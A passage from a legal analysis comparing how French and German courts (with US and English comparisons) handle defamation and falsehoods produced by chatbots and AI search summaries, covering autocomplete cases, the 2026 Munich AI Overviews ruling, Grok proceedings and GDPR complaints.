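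A company will usually fail to show serious inquiry. A journalist can show notes, documents and calls to the other side. When a chatbot answers from its training alone, there has been no inquiry, and an invented newspaper article weakens the defence further. If the system searches the web, the company can at least show which pages it fetched, but if those pages concern somebody else with the same name, the inquiry was poor. An automatic source check, of the kind that might have caught the error in the Overview about Wolf River, could count as inquiry by the company, and would be its best evidence when the check worked but the source was wrong.

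On this reading, good faith is close to a negligence rule with the burden of proof on the defendant. It suits machine-written text better than the English public interest defence, because judges can assess wording and inquiry without identifying anyone who held a belief. But French courts usually judge a publisher's good faith by the author's conduct, so they would have to accept the system's design as a substitute.

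Under the influence of the European Court of Human Rights, French courts have loosened the conditions for good faith on matters of public interest. Judges now first ask whether the words contribute to a debate of general interest and rest on a sufficient factual basis. If so, they apply the four conditions less strictly, especially those on animosity and wording. In 2022 the Cour de cassation upheld a finding of good faith for the journalist who started the French counterpart of #MeToo by naming a television executive. *Crim 11 juin 2013* (2013) shows that judges can also require less inquiry. The court let stand the acquittal of a member of parliament who had defamed journalists at the magazine *Paris Match*, despite the objection that he had not asked them for comment.

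This loosening would help a chatbot that summarises press reports about a minister under investigation and slightly overstates them, but not one that invents the investigation, because the invented claim lacks a sufficient factual basis.

### Who answers for text written on request

French law also requires somebody to prosecute or sue. For the printed press, article 42 of the 1881 law places liability first on the publication director or publisher, then on the author, the printer and the seller, in that order. Under article 43, the author becomes an accomplice when the director is on trial. The director is liable because he could have stopped publication. French victims do not have to investigate how a newsroom divides its work, so they can usually avoid the search for responsible individuals that Starbuck faces.

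Article 93-3 of a law of 29 July 1982 adapts this order of liability to broadcasting and online services. The publication director is liable if the message was "fixed" before it reached the public, meaning that it existed in a settled form that he could have checked. If it was not fixed, as in a live broadcast, the author is liable or, failing an author, the producer, the person who initiated the service. When a company provides the service, its legal representative is the publication director.

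French courts have interpreted "fixed" broadly. In *Radio France v. France* (2004), a news station had repeated an accusation about a former official's conduct during the Second World War. The courts treated the repeats as fixed in advance and convicted the publication director. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this rule together with the presumption of bad faith, because the director could still defend himself. The Cour d'appel de Paris went further in the *Lyonnaise de garantie* case. It found that Google's suggestions were fixed in advance because Google had built the database and the algorithms, and the system was designed to anticipate what users would type.

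That reasoning fits an AI Overview if Google stores the summary and shows it to many people, but it fits a chatbot poorly, because the answer is generated as the user reads it. No publication director could have checked it beforehand, so it resembles a live broadcast. A claimant could point out that the company chose to show the text without reviewing it first, but a radio station makes the same choice when it broadcasts live.

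If nobody fixed the answer, liability passes to the author. The user is a plausible author only if he asked for the accusation. If Fred Riehl had asked his question in France, he would have been the accusation's reader, not its author. If there is no author, the producer is liable, which could lead back to the company's chief executive. Google argued in the *Lyonnaise* case that a producer is only someone who creates a service for exchanging opinions, and that search suggestions are not such a service. An AI company would make the same argument about a chatbot that answers factual questions.

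The law is more lenient when the words come from users. Since 2009 a publication director has not been liable for a forum contribution if he did not know about it before it was posted and removed it promptly once he did. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports a case from that year in which a forum operator deleted messages about a journalist and then deliberately put them back. He could not deny knowing about them, and the Paris court fined him €1,000. AI companies would like this protection, but a chatbot's answer is not a user's contribution.

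Companies cannot be criminally liable for these offences, because Article 43-1 of the 1881 law exempts them from the general rule of corporate criminal liability. A company can still have to pay damages, because employers are liable in civil law for the acts of their agents. In both the *Lyonnaise* and the *Kriss Laure* cases, the courts held Google's chief executive responsible as publication director and Google liable for damages on that basis. If no individual is responsible, the claim against the company tends to fail too.

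Most AI companies are American, which makes it harder to hold them liable in France. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris accepted that Larry Page could be treated as publication director under French law, despite Google's argument that the order of liability did not apply to foreign publishers. But in June 2019 the criminal chamber of the Cour de cassation held that this order does not apply to a website published abroad, even where the words are meant for French readers. A prosecutor must then prove somebody's personal part in the offence under ordinary criminal law. As in the United States, it is hard to find a responsible person when no person carried out the process. Mistral, which is based in Paris, would therefore be an easier defendant than OpenAI.

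### Google Suggest

The best evidence of how French courts would treat a chatbot comes from lawsuits over autocomplete, which Google added to its French search engine in September 2008. The feature completes a query as the user types, based largely on what other people have searched for.

In the 2010 case, a man with a three-year suspended sentence for corrupting a minor found that Google suggested "rapist", "satanist" and "prison" alongside his name (Inforrm, *Google found liable for defamation by French court*, 2010). He said he had tried to contact Google about it (Weintraub, *French court convicts Google CEO Eric Schmidt of defamation*, 2010). On 8 September 2010 the Paris trial court held Google and its CEO, Eric Schmidt, liable for defamation. It found the combinations defamatory at least by insinuation (Karapapa and Borghi, *Search engine liability for autocomplete suggestions*, 2015).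 It also doubted that the algorithm alone decided what appeared, since Yahoo offered completely different suggestions for the same name.

The Paris appeal court reversed the judgment against Google on 14 December 2011, and the Cour de cassation upheld the reversal on 19 February 2013. The words remained defamatory in their literal sense. But in judging intent, the courts considered that the feature's function was to lead users to websites about the subject, and they accepted that Google had acted in good faith.

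On the same December day, the Paris appeal court ruled against Google in the *Lyonnaise de garantie* case. Typing the first part of the insurance company's name produced the suggestion "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" ("escroc" means "crook"). The company complained on 28 October 2010, and a bailiff found the suggestion still there on 7 December. The company sued for insult rather than defamation, because "crook" attributes no specific fact.

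Google argued that the suggestion did not express any human thought. The appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Google's business was circulating human thoughts online and that the algorithm only arranged and presented them. Google already filtered out pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions, which showed that people could intervene. Schmidt had known about the complaint and done nothing. The court upheld damages of one euro and an order to remove the suggestion.

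The Cour de cassation (2013) quashed that judgment on 19 June 2013. In a single paragraph of reasoning, it described the feature as "purely automatic in its functioning and random in its results". It therefore found that Google, in displaying the keywords, had no will to make the remark or to give the words any meaning beyond their juxtaposition and their function as a search aid. The court sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles.

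Some accounts of this ruling overstate what the court decided. Karapapa and Borghi quote it as finding that Google's filters were irrelevant and that the display had no intrinsic meaning, but those passages come from Google's arguments, which are printed after the judgment. The court did not discuss the filters or the complaint, which Google had refused to act on. On the broadest reading of the ruling, complaining to Google makes no difference, because an automatic process does not express Google's will before or after the complaint.

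### From keywords to sentences

Slaw's *Can a Search Suggestion Be Defamatory? (Revisited)*, a post on a Canadian legal blog, interprets the ruling to mean that fully automated results express nobody's intention and so cannot be an intentional wrong such as defamation. If that is right, chatbot output cannot be defamation in France either. A language model is as automatic as a search suggestion, and its results are more literally random, since the software usually picks each next word by a weighted draw. OpenAI no more intended to accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement than Google intended to call an insurer a crook.

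The argument is strong because it follows from the requirement of intent. Courts also have to interpret criminal law strictly, and the 1881 law is criminal law even when a civil court applies it. In 2009, an English judge held on similar grounds that Google was not the publisher of its search snippets.

But the June 2013 ruling depended on what the words were and what they were for, as well as on automation. "Lyonnaise de garantie escroc" is not a sentence, and may be a question that other people have typed or a topic they were curious about. A sentence from a chatbot such as "The company's director was convicted of fraud in 2019" has a meaning of its own, which readers can understand without clicking on anything. Nor are its words combined by accident, since developers train models to produce sentences that make sense.

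The suggestions also had a different purpose, which was to help users search, whereas people use a chatbot to get an answer. In the February 2013 case, the court accepted Google's good faith because of the feature's function, even though the words were literally defamatory. If courts judge chatbots by function in the same way, the company should lose, because a chatbot's function is to tell users things. Google could make a better case for AI Overviews, which appear in a search engine and link to websites, but that case weakens if users read the summary without opening the links.

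The appeal court's 2011 reasoning, which the Cour de cassation rejected for keywords, fits a chatbot's sentences much better. A company that sells fluent answers has decided to put statements into circulation, even if it has not chosen any of them. In May 2013, a month before the Cour de cassation's ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a view of autocomplete similar to the appeal court's. It considered what readers understood, rather than what Google wanted to express as the Cour de cassation did, and reasoned that users expect the suggested words to have some real connection with the name.

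French courts will probably refuse to treat a chatbot's sentences as meaningless keywords. But they may be reluctant to presume bad faith in an executive who had never heard of the victim, at least for the first false answer. That reluctance should disappear after a complaint, because somebody at the company then knows what the words mean and whom they hurt, and leaving the system unchanged is a human choice. Lower courts could take this view without openly contradicting the June 2013 ruling, which did not mention Google's refusal to act.

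### The bar on ordinary negligence claims

In other countries, a victim who cannot prove intent might sue for negligence instead. French law has a general rule that anyone who causes harm through fault must repair it, but on 12 July 2000 the full court of the Cour de cassation held that claimants cannot use that rule to recover for abuses of free expression that the 1881 law punishes.

Without the bar, claimants who missed the three-month deadline could bring an ordinary civil claim instead. That claim has a time limit of five years, which normally starts when the victim finds out, and it does not involve article 53 or the ten days for proving truth. The safeguards of the press law would then mean little. But in chatbot cases the bar also stops claimants from relying on careless design. A French company in Wolf River's position could not win by proving that Google should have checked its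 summaries against the cited pages, unless it found a way round the press law.

In October 2013, four months after the Cour de cassation's ruling, the Paris trial court found a way around it. A man and his company had sued over Google suggestions that linked them with "crook" and "sect". As Karapapa and Borghi recount, the court accepted that laws about human thought could not apply to what a machine produces, but held that the machine's owner was still liable under ordinary civil law. It found Google negligent for labelling the searches "related" without telling users how unreliable that label was, which led people to think the words were relevant to the person.

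This argument is clever and seems consistent, because the bar covers only abuses of expression. Under it, an AI company that persuades a court that its chatbot's output is not expression escapes the 1881 law. But the company also loses the protection of that law's deadlines and formalities, and then faces a claim for careless design with a five-year time limit. If it accepts that the output is expression, it keeps those protections but has to show good faith. The argument comes from a trial court, though, and higher courts might think it evades the 2000 ruling.

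The bar does not cover attacks on products or services, which French courts treat as disparagement under ordinary civil law. In 2009 the Paris commercial court considered Google's search suggestions for Direct Energie, an energy supplier, which listed "scam" first. It found that the suggestions cast suspicion on the company's commercial conduct and that the company's request for removal was justified. If a summary drives away a business's customers by criticising its solar panels and also calls its director a fraudster, the business may therefore be better off than the director. Calling the business itself a fraud is closer to defamation, and a claimant who chooses the wrong category can lose the case.

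Victims who mainly want the accusation removed have other options. Under the 2004 statute on the digital economy, a judge can order measures to prevent or stop harm caused by online content. The order can be made against anyone able to help, without first finding that person at fault. If a claimant describes the content as defamatory, the judge will probably still apply the tests of the press law. Data protection law is another route, as in England. Karapapa and Borghi argue that many people could use it to get autocomplete suggestions about themselves removed, even if the suggestions caused no harm.

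### Grok and Holocaust denial

The best-known French proceedings over a chatbot's words concern Holocaust denial rather than defamation. In November 2025 Grok replied in French to an X user that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus. Human rights groups filed complaints, and Paris prosecutors added the reply to an existing investigation of X. Grok later generated posts acknowledging that the reply was wrong. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices. By then they were also looking into sexualised images that Grok had made of real people.

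Article 24 bis of the 1881 law makes it an offence to dispute the crimes against humanity defined for the Nuremberg trials, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. It protects the memory of the victims and public order rather than any living person's reputation. Prosecutors can act without the victim's complaint that they need in cases of defamation of a private person, and they have a year to start proceedings instead of three months. Defendants cannot use the article 35 defence to prove that the denial was true. Courts presume bad faith in defamation cases, but under article 24 bis prosecutors must show intent, which judges can infer from the text.

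Grok's reply appeared on a public social network, so the case avoids one of the difficulties with private chatbot answers, but the others remain. Denial is a press offence, so the companies behind X and Grok cannot commit it, and prosecutors have to find an individual to hold responsible for a sentence that no individual wrote. If the defence argues that an automatic process excludes any will to speak, a French court will have to decide whether the ruling on keywords covers a complete sentence. Companies can be convicted of offences outside the press law, such as those concerning sexual images, so X could be convicted over Grok's pictures even if not over its words.

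## Germany: orders to stop without proof of fault

A German court can order a defendant to stop spreading a falsehood regardless of fault, whereas a French court needs somebody whose intent it can presume. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I applied the German rule to the AI Overviews that had described two publishers as running scams. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), probably contains the most detailed reasoning so far on who is responsible for an AI summary ("LG" stands for *Landgericht*, a regional court).

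### The search for a publisher and the word "scam"

One claimant is a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam").

On 20 January 2026 this search brought up an Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing names and web addresses to avoid being traced. It ended with advice for victims. Six days later the same search produced a differently worded answer, which added that the company billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after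 phone calls that had never happened.

Both answers falsely connected the publishers to other firms. The Overviews cited a law firm's warning that was not about the publishers, and none of the pages Google linked to mentioned such a connection. As in Wolf River's case, the system had apparently combined material about different companies.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal warning by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the Overview changed to tell readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning and argued that the matter was over.

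### Stopping and paying

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code originally protected property. If water from a neighbour's broken drain keeps flooding your garden, you can make him stop it, even if he maintained the drain well. Courts long ago extended the section to the reputation of both people and companies, which they protect under section 823. The Munich court restated the rule in paragraph 31 of its judgment, saying that a "disturber" must stop an unlawful interference whether or not he is at fault.

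German law distinguishes direct disturbers from indirect ones. A direct disturber causes the interference by its own conduct. An indirect disturber knowingly contributes to someone else's interference, as a company does when it hosts a forum on which a user posts a libel. Courts generally order an indirect disturber to stop only if it has breached a duty to check, and for online services that duty usually begins with a complaint. Google argued that it was at most an indirect disturber, which would make the care it took relevant again.

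Unlike orders to stop, damages require proof of fault, which under section 823 means intent or negligence. Section 824, which covers false factual claims that endanger a business's credit, requires that the speaker knew or should have known that the claim was false. The publishers asked only for an order, so the court did not have to consider how carefully Google had built or tested its system. In Germany, a company in Wolf River's position could have the invented lawsuit removed without evidence on that point, but it would need such evidence to recover its losses from the cancelled contracts.

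The publishers also chose a fast procedure, the interim injunction, in which a claimant has to make the facts credible, often with sworn statements, but does not have to prove them fully. The court ruled a little over four months after the first Overview appeared.

### Whose statement was it?

The court classed Google as a direct disturber because it considered the Overview to be Google's own statement. One reason was that Google's system had answered a question with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that appeared in none of the sources and added recommendations, rather than simply listing links or extracts.

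The court gave more weight to the content. No linked page connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of switching between those firms' names, so these claims originated with Google's system. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that only Google could influence the algorithms.

Finally, the court considered what would happen to victims if Google were only an indirect disturber. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation. Google would have to act only on obvious violations, so if establishing the truth took some research, the victim would have no remedy against anyone. American opponents of section 230 immunity for AI text make much the same argument.

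The argument from content is the strongest, but it covers only invented claims. The argument from form covers more, because even a faithful summary has its own wording and structure. The court applied it to some of the accusations. Google said that complaints about unanswered letters and repeated payment demands came from customer reviews. The court replied that Google had at least adopted them by turning them into its own statements, which did not appear in those words in any review. On that reasoning, an Overview that accurately paraphrases a libellous newspaper report could also be Google's statement, which is close to the English rule on repeating an allegation.

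*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood in the Munich case as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual. There was a precedent, though, in February 2024, when the Kiel Regional Court ruled against a business information service whose software had matched an official notice to the wrong company and reported that the company was to be struck off for lack of assets. The court treated the service as a direct disturber even though no employee had made the match. The Munich court applied similar reasoning to a system that writes whole paragraphs.

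### Users who could have checked the links

Google argued that the links show sensible users that an Overview is based on other people's content, and that users know not to trust AI text blindly. The court accepted that users can check, but said a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could have found the truth with more research.

Because some people read only the front page, German courts hold publishers responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The court applied the same rule to Overviews, since they make sense on their own and the one at issue contained no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that Overviews would be much less useful than Google claims if users had to open every link. Judge Cason gave far more weight to warnings in *Walters*, as the House of Lords did to the accompanying text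 in *Charleston*.

### Why the Digital Services Act did not help

Under the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation from 2022, a hosting service is not liable for illegal material that its users store unless it knows about the material and fails to act promptly. Google relied on this protection, but the court held that a company that makes its own statement is doing more than hosting.

The protection might not have blocked this claim anyway. Article 6(4) of the Act leaves national courts free to order a service to end or prevent an infringement, and the court cited a 2025 decision in which the Frankfurt Higher Regional Court read this as covering civil claims for an order to stop. Section 230 is broader because it can also block requests for such orders. In Europe, the classification of an Overview may therefore matter most in a suit for damages, which the Munich publishers did not bring.

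PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes the ruling as dismantling a shield that Google has had in Germany since the early 2000s. That is true for AI Overviews if the ruling stands, but the court kept the shield in place for ordinary search results.

### Autocomplete in 2013, search results in 2018

The court's main difficulty was that two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had made Google's duties depend on a complaint.

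In the 2013 case, Google's autocomplete suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" after a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice treated the suggestions as Google's own content because its software processed users' searches and produced the combinations. But the court described Google's wrong as a failure to prevent harm and held it responsible only for what it could reasonably prevent. As a rule, Google had to check a suggestion only once it knew of the possible violation.

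In 2018 the court ruled on ordinary search results. A couple wanted Google to stop listing pages on which forum users had insulted them. The court held that people need search engines to use the internet sensibly, and that a general duty to check results would threaten the existence of search engines. Google has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and usually cannot establish the facts. It therefore has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance.

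The Munich court distinguished both cases:

| | Autocomplete (2013) | Search results (2018) | AI Overview (Munich, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google shows | Suggested search terms | Links and extracts from other sites | A written answer |
| Whose content | Google's | The websites' | Google's |
| When Google must act | After a complaint | After a complaint about an obvious violation | The court did not need to decide whether a complaint is necessary |
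| Could Google check it? | Once it knows of a possible violation | Rarely, as it has no contact with the authors | Yes, by comparing the text with its sources |

The court also considered Overviews dispensable because a list of links already makes the flood of information manageable. The argument that the internet depends on search engines therefore does not extend to the summaries above the links. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

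These distinctions are convincing for the 2018 decision but less so for the 2013 one, in which the Federal Court of Justice called the autocomplete suggestions Google's own and still required a complaint. The Munich court's answer was that autocomplete suggests a question, while an Overview formulates the reply. Readers do take away something different from each, but that does not make it easier for Google to discover a false sentence before someone reports it, and the difficulty of discovery was a large part of the reason for requiring a complaint in 2013. Google will presumably argue this on appeal.

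### Did the complaint matter?

The Munich court suggested in paragraph 45 that Google's duty to check an Overview might arise only after somebody has pointed out that it may be unlawful. It did not have to decide this, because the result was the same either way. The publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The court was firmer that a complaint, if necessary, need not show an obvious violation, since Google can compare an Overview with its source pages without contacting their authors.

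It is uncertain whether a German court would issue an order against a company that had received no complaint before the lawsuit. The "direct disturber" label suggests that it would, and the court did not mention complaints in its official reasoning for that label. But a higher court could uphold the order on the narrower ground that Google had ignored a warning.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement it was. That is probably right, partly because a German claimant who sues without first sending a warning has to pay for the lawsuit if the defendant gives in at once. Most claimants will therefore complain first, whatever the law on disturbers requires.

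### Truth, opinion and a speaker without convictions

Google argued that the publishers had not shown that the accusations were false. The court held that, for most of the accusations, the publishers did not have to. When a statement seriously damages someone's reputation, German civil courts apply a rule from the criminal law of defamation that requires the speaker to prove the statement true. Google offered bad reviews from consumer websites as evidence, but the court held that anonymous reviews do not prove what they allege.

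The burden of proof shifts to the defendant only for damaging statements. The Overview also described one of the publishers' supposed partners as a debt collection firm. Working with a debt collector is respectable enough that the burden stayed with the publishers, and they lost on this point because their sworn statement did not mention it. They also lost on a sentence that appeared in neither Overview, and together paid a fifth of the court costs.

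The court treated some of the accusations, such as "known for dubious business practices", as opinions. German law protects opinions strongly, even harsh and unfair ones, but courts weigh the speaker's freedom against the harm. This opinion had weaker protection because it rested on the false link to the other firms. The court added that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it did not express anyone's conviction. It saw the Overviews mainly as a business activity and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate.

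The German approach is more flexible than the English honest opinion defence, which fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion. In Germany the absence of a human opinion is only one factor weighed against the company, which might still win if its summary drew a harsh conclusion from true facts.

### What the order requires

The offending text was gone by the time of the hearing, and Google said there was no longer any danger of repetition. German courts presume that danger after a first violation. A defendant can normally rebut the presumption only by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any further breach, and Google had not signed one. By its own account of how the system works, Google also could not rule out that the algorithms would generate the accusations again. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) concludes that switching off a particular answer is not enough.

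Google can be fined up to €250,000, payable to the state, for each breach of the order, and in theory its managers could go to prison. Fault matters at this stage because Germany's Constitutional Court held decades ago that a court may impose such a fine only if the party was at fault for the breach, since the fine is partly a punishment. Google should therefore escape the fine if the accusation reappears despite everything it could reasonably have done, but not if it reappears because nobody installed a filter. The judge who enforces the order would then examine much the same evidence as an American jury in a negligence case. The large difference is that Google would already know exactly which falsehood it has to prevent.

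Reworded statements will also cause disputes. German courts generally extend an order to later statements with the same core, which suits a system whose wording varies. But the Munich order prohibits the accusations as they appeared in the two Overviews, and Google could argue that a milder version falls outside it. The court refused to limit the order to Germany because other EU countries recognise such judgments.

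Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). No decision on the appeal seems to have been published by early December. The Munich Higher Regional Court will make the final decision in the interim proceedings, because German procedure does not allow such cases to go on to the Federal Court of Justice. A binding national ruling would require an ordinary lawsuit, which could take years.

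### Grok's post about Campact

The Hamburg Regional Court reached a similar result eight months before the Munich court. On 6 August 2025, Grok gave a user of X a list of German organisations purportedly heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with a comment that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an injunction against xAI.

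In LG Hamburg (2025) the court granted the order to stop on 23 September without a hearing, because the post was still online. xAI had the burden of showing that the claim was true because, in the context of the post, it damaged Campact's reputation. The court had given xAI an opportunity to respond, but xAI submitted nothing on whether the claim was true, so the court treated it as false.

It made no difference to the court that an AI had written the post, because Grok describes its answers as based on facts and users would therefore not discount them. The court held xAI responsible because it ran the account and had adopted the statements by presenting them there. The order is a weak precedent, since it has only one sentence on each of these points and the amount in dispute was only €10,000. In one respect, the result is easier to defend than Munich's, because Grok posts publicly under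 its own name on an account that xAI controls, without links or search results around the text that might suggest somebody else is speaking.

The Hamburg court took jurisdiction because the post was in German, replied to a German user and concerned a German association. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can use X and Grok. A chatbot's private answer in English to a user in Berlin might not meet the same test.

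### The professor who was somebody else

The Aachen Regional Court made the most recent order, in autumn 2026. The claimant is a doctor who was a professor and chief physician at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, a chat-like version of search, wrote when someone entered his name with the word *Freistellung* (release from duties). According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the answer attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former professor.

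The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action. His lawyer's warning of 15 September had no effect either, and searches with other terms produced similar texts. By 8 October, less than six weeks after the doctor first heard of the statements, the court had prohibited them, as Schebitz (2026) reported that day in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*.

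The Aachen court held Google responsible as a disturber. Google would have been responsible even under the old rules for autocomplete, because it had received a detailed complaint and refused to act. The complaint was correct and explained the error, but a person or an automatic process at Google rejected it.

### Berlin and Frankfurt

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II described the same product quite differently. In LG Berlin II (2026), it refused a perfume company's request to stop Google's Overviews and AI Mode from naming the company's brands when users asked for *Duftzwillinge*, cheap perfumes that imitate expensive ones.

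The court held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an Overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. This would be so even if the text did not expressly refer to its source, and Google did not have to distance itself from the text. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the answer's content, which depended on what others had published.

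Much of the difference arises because the claim was for trademark infringement. The test in European trademark law is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and hardly anyone who reads a list of imitation perfumes thinks that Google is selling them. The texts also stayed close to the pages they linked to, whereas the Munich Overviews contained accusations that no page had made. SKW Schwarz therefore considers the decisions compatible, and suggests that a provider's risk grows as a text departs from its sources and begins to evaluate them.

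This reconciles the outcomes better than the reasoning. The courts disagreed about what users think they are reading and whether Google controls the answer, and neither question depends on the field of law. Grünecker finds the Berlin view closer to how AI search works. That view fits a faithful summary, but it cannot explain where the link between the publishers and the other firms came from, because the Berlin court treated the content as depending entirely on what third parties had published. The Berlin decision also leaves open what happens after a complaint, because the perfume company expressly declined to argue that Google had ignored one.

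On 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected an earlier application by a group of doctors, who had objected under competition law to an Overview about penis enlargement surgery. The doctors lost because the court considered the text not to be false when read in context. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, however, the court accepted that a false Overview could unlawfully hinder other businesses. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* adds that claimants would not have to prove Google's dominance each time, because its special status under German competition law is already settled. Competition law suits a business that competes with Google for readers' attention, but it would be of little use to the doctor in Aachen.

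### Data protection, for people only

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not protect companies, so the Munich publishers could not rely on it. The EU's AI Act did not help them either, since the court noted that it adds at most a complaint to a supervisory authority to victims' existing remedies.

The GDPR gives individuals a claim that does not depend on reputation. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can ask the company for a correction, complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer, complained to an authority.

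The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb filed the complaint in Norway on 20 March 2025. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT's story was that the boys, aged seven and ten, were found dead in a pond in Trondheim in December 2020. The age gap between the complainant's real sons was similar. He had written to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model to produce accurate results about him, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

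noyb treats OpenAI's warnings about mistakes, which helped the company in Georgia, as an admission that the product cannot meet the accuracy requirement. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which improves accuracy. noyb concedes that the story is now less likely to recur, but objects that the original conversation still exists.

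OpenAI has a better defence. The GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose of the processing, and OpenAI could say that its purpose is to generate plausible text. This is hard to reconcile with a product that people use to look things up. The authority would still have to decide what OpenAI could have done to take "every reasonable step", and what deletion means for a model that stores no entry for Holmen to remove.

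Under the GDPR, much as under the Civil Code, the role of fault depends on the remedy. An authority can order a correction without finding fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that authorities can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and that a company in breach must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault. A German victim who wants compensation may therefore do better under the GDPR than under section 823 of the Civil Code, where the claimant normally has to prove negligence.

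It is less clear which rules a German court should apply when an individual wants only an order to stop. The Munich court noted that the GDPR in principle takes precedence over national law where it applies, but the Aachen court protected the doctor under the rules on disturbers. The choice could affect who has to prove what. In a 2022 case about search results, the Court of Justice required the person seeking removal to provide whatever evidence could reasonably be expected of them to show that the information was manifestly inaccurate, but the Munich court put the burden of proof on Google.

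Enforcement by the authorities has been slow. noyb argued that Norway should handle Holmen's complaint, because OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions about the model and might exist mainly to put the company under a lenient regulator, but the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. noyb records an update from the Commission on 30 June 2025 and lists the case as pending, and no decision seems to have followed. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches connected with ChatGPT. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

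## The same false answer under four laws

Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck, Wolf River and the Munich publishers sued over different falsehoods, with different readers and losses, so it is hard to tell how much the law affected their results. An invented case allows a better comparison because the facts can stay the same in all four countries.

Suppose a woman runs a small accounting practice in the country whose law applies. A client asks a chatbot whether she is reliable, and it answers that she has a 2019 conviction for embezzlement. She has no criminal record, and no source reports one. The client believes the answer and moves to another firm, so she loses 6,000 dollars, pounds or euros a year in fees. Nobody at the company that built and runs the chatbot has heard of her. The company prints the usual warning about mistakes under each answer.

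Each variant changes one fact. In the first, the client does not believe the answer and stays. In the second, the accused woman complains, and the chatbot then repeats the accusation to 500 more people. In the third, she is a well-known politician who has kept her practice. In the fourth, a user who knows she is innocent gets the chatbot to write the accusation and posts it online, where the client reads it.

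The results in the table are predictions, because no court in these four countries seems to have awarded damages for a false statement that a chatbot wrote. "Firm" means an established rule settles the result, whoever wrote the words. "Likely" means courts would have to extend an older rule or follow a few lower-court decisions. "Open" means the result depends on a question the courts have not settled.

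| Facts | Law | Who must prove what | Damages | Order to stop | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client believes it | US | She: negligence and loss | Lost fees, if she can show a workable precaution | Only after winning, in some states | Open |
| Client believes it | England | She: publication and serious harm. Company: truth | Modest, without fault | Yes, after winning | Likely |
| Client believes it | France | She: the words and their publication. Company: good faith or truth | Small, if any | Possible | Open |
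| Client believes it | Germany | Company: truth. She: negligence, for damages only | Lost fees, if she shows negligence | Yes | Likely |
| Client disbelieves it | US | As above | None | No | Likely |
| Client disbelieves it | England | As above, but she cannot show serious harm | None | No | Likely |
| Client disbelieves it | France | As above | Symbolic at most | Possible | Open |
| Client disbelieves it | Germany | As above | None | Yes | Likely |
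| Complaint, then 500 readers | US | She: negligence, or actual malice for punitive damages | Later losses | Only after winning, in some states | Open |
| Complaint, then 500 readers | England | As above | All losses, and a larger award | Yes, after winning | Likely |
| Complaint, then 500 readers | France | Company: good faith, which is now hard to show | Yes, if she sues in time | Yes | Likely |
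| Complaint, then 500 readers | Germany | She: negligence, now easy to show | Later losses | Yes | Likely, close to firm |
| Politician | US | She: actual malice | None | No | Firm |
| Politician | England | Same as for a private person | Modest | Yes, after winning | Likely |
| Politician | France | Same, unless the accusation concerns her office | Small, if any | Possible | Open |
| Politician | Germany | Same as for a private person | Lost fees, if she shows negligence | Yes | Likely |
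| User prompts and posts it | US | She: the user's fault, which is easy to show | From the user | Against the user, after winning, in some states | Firm for the user, open for the company |
| User prompts and posts it | England | She: serious harm. User: truth | From the user | Against the user | Firm for the user, open for the company |
| User prompts and posts it | France | User: good faith or truth | From the user | Against the user | Firm for the user, open for the company |
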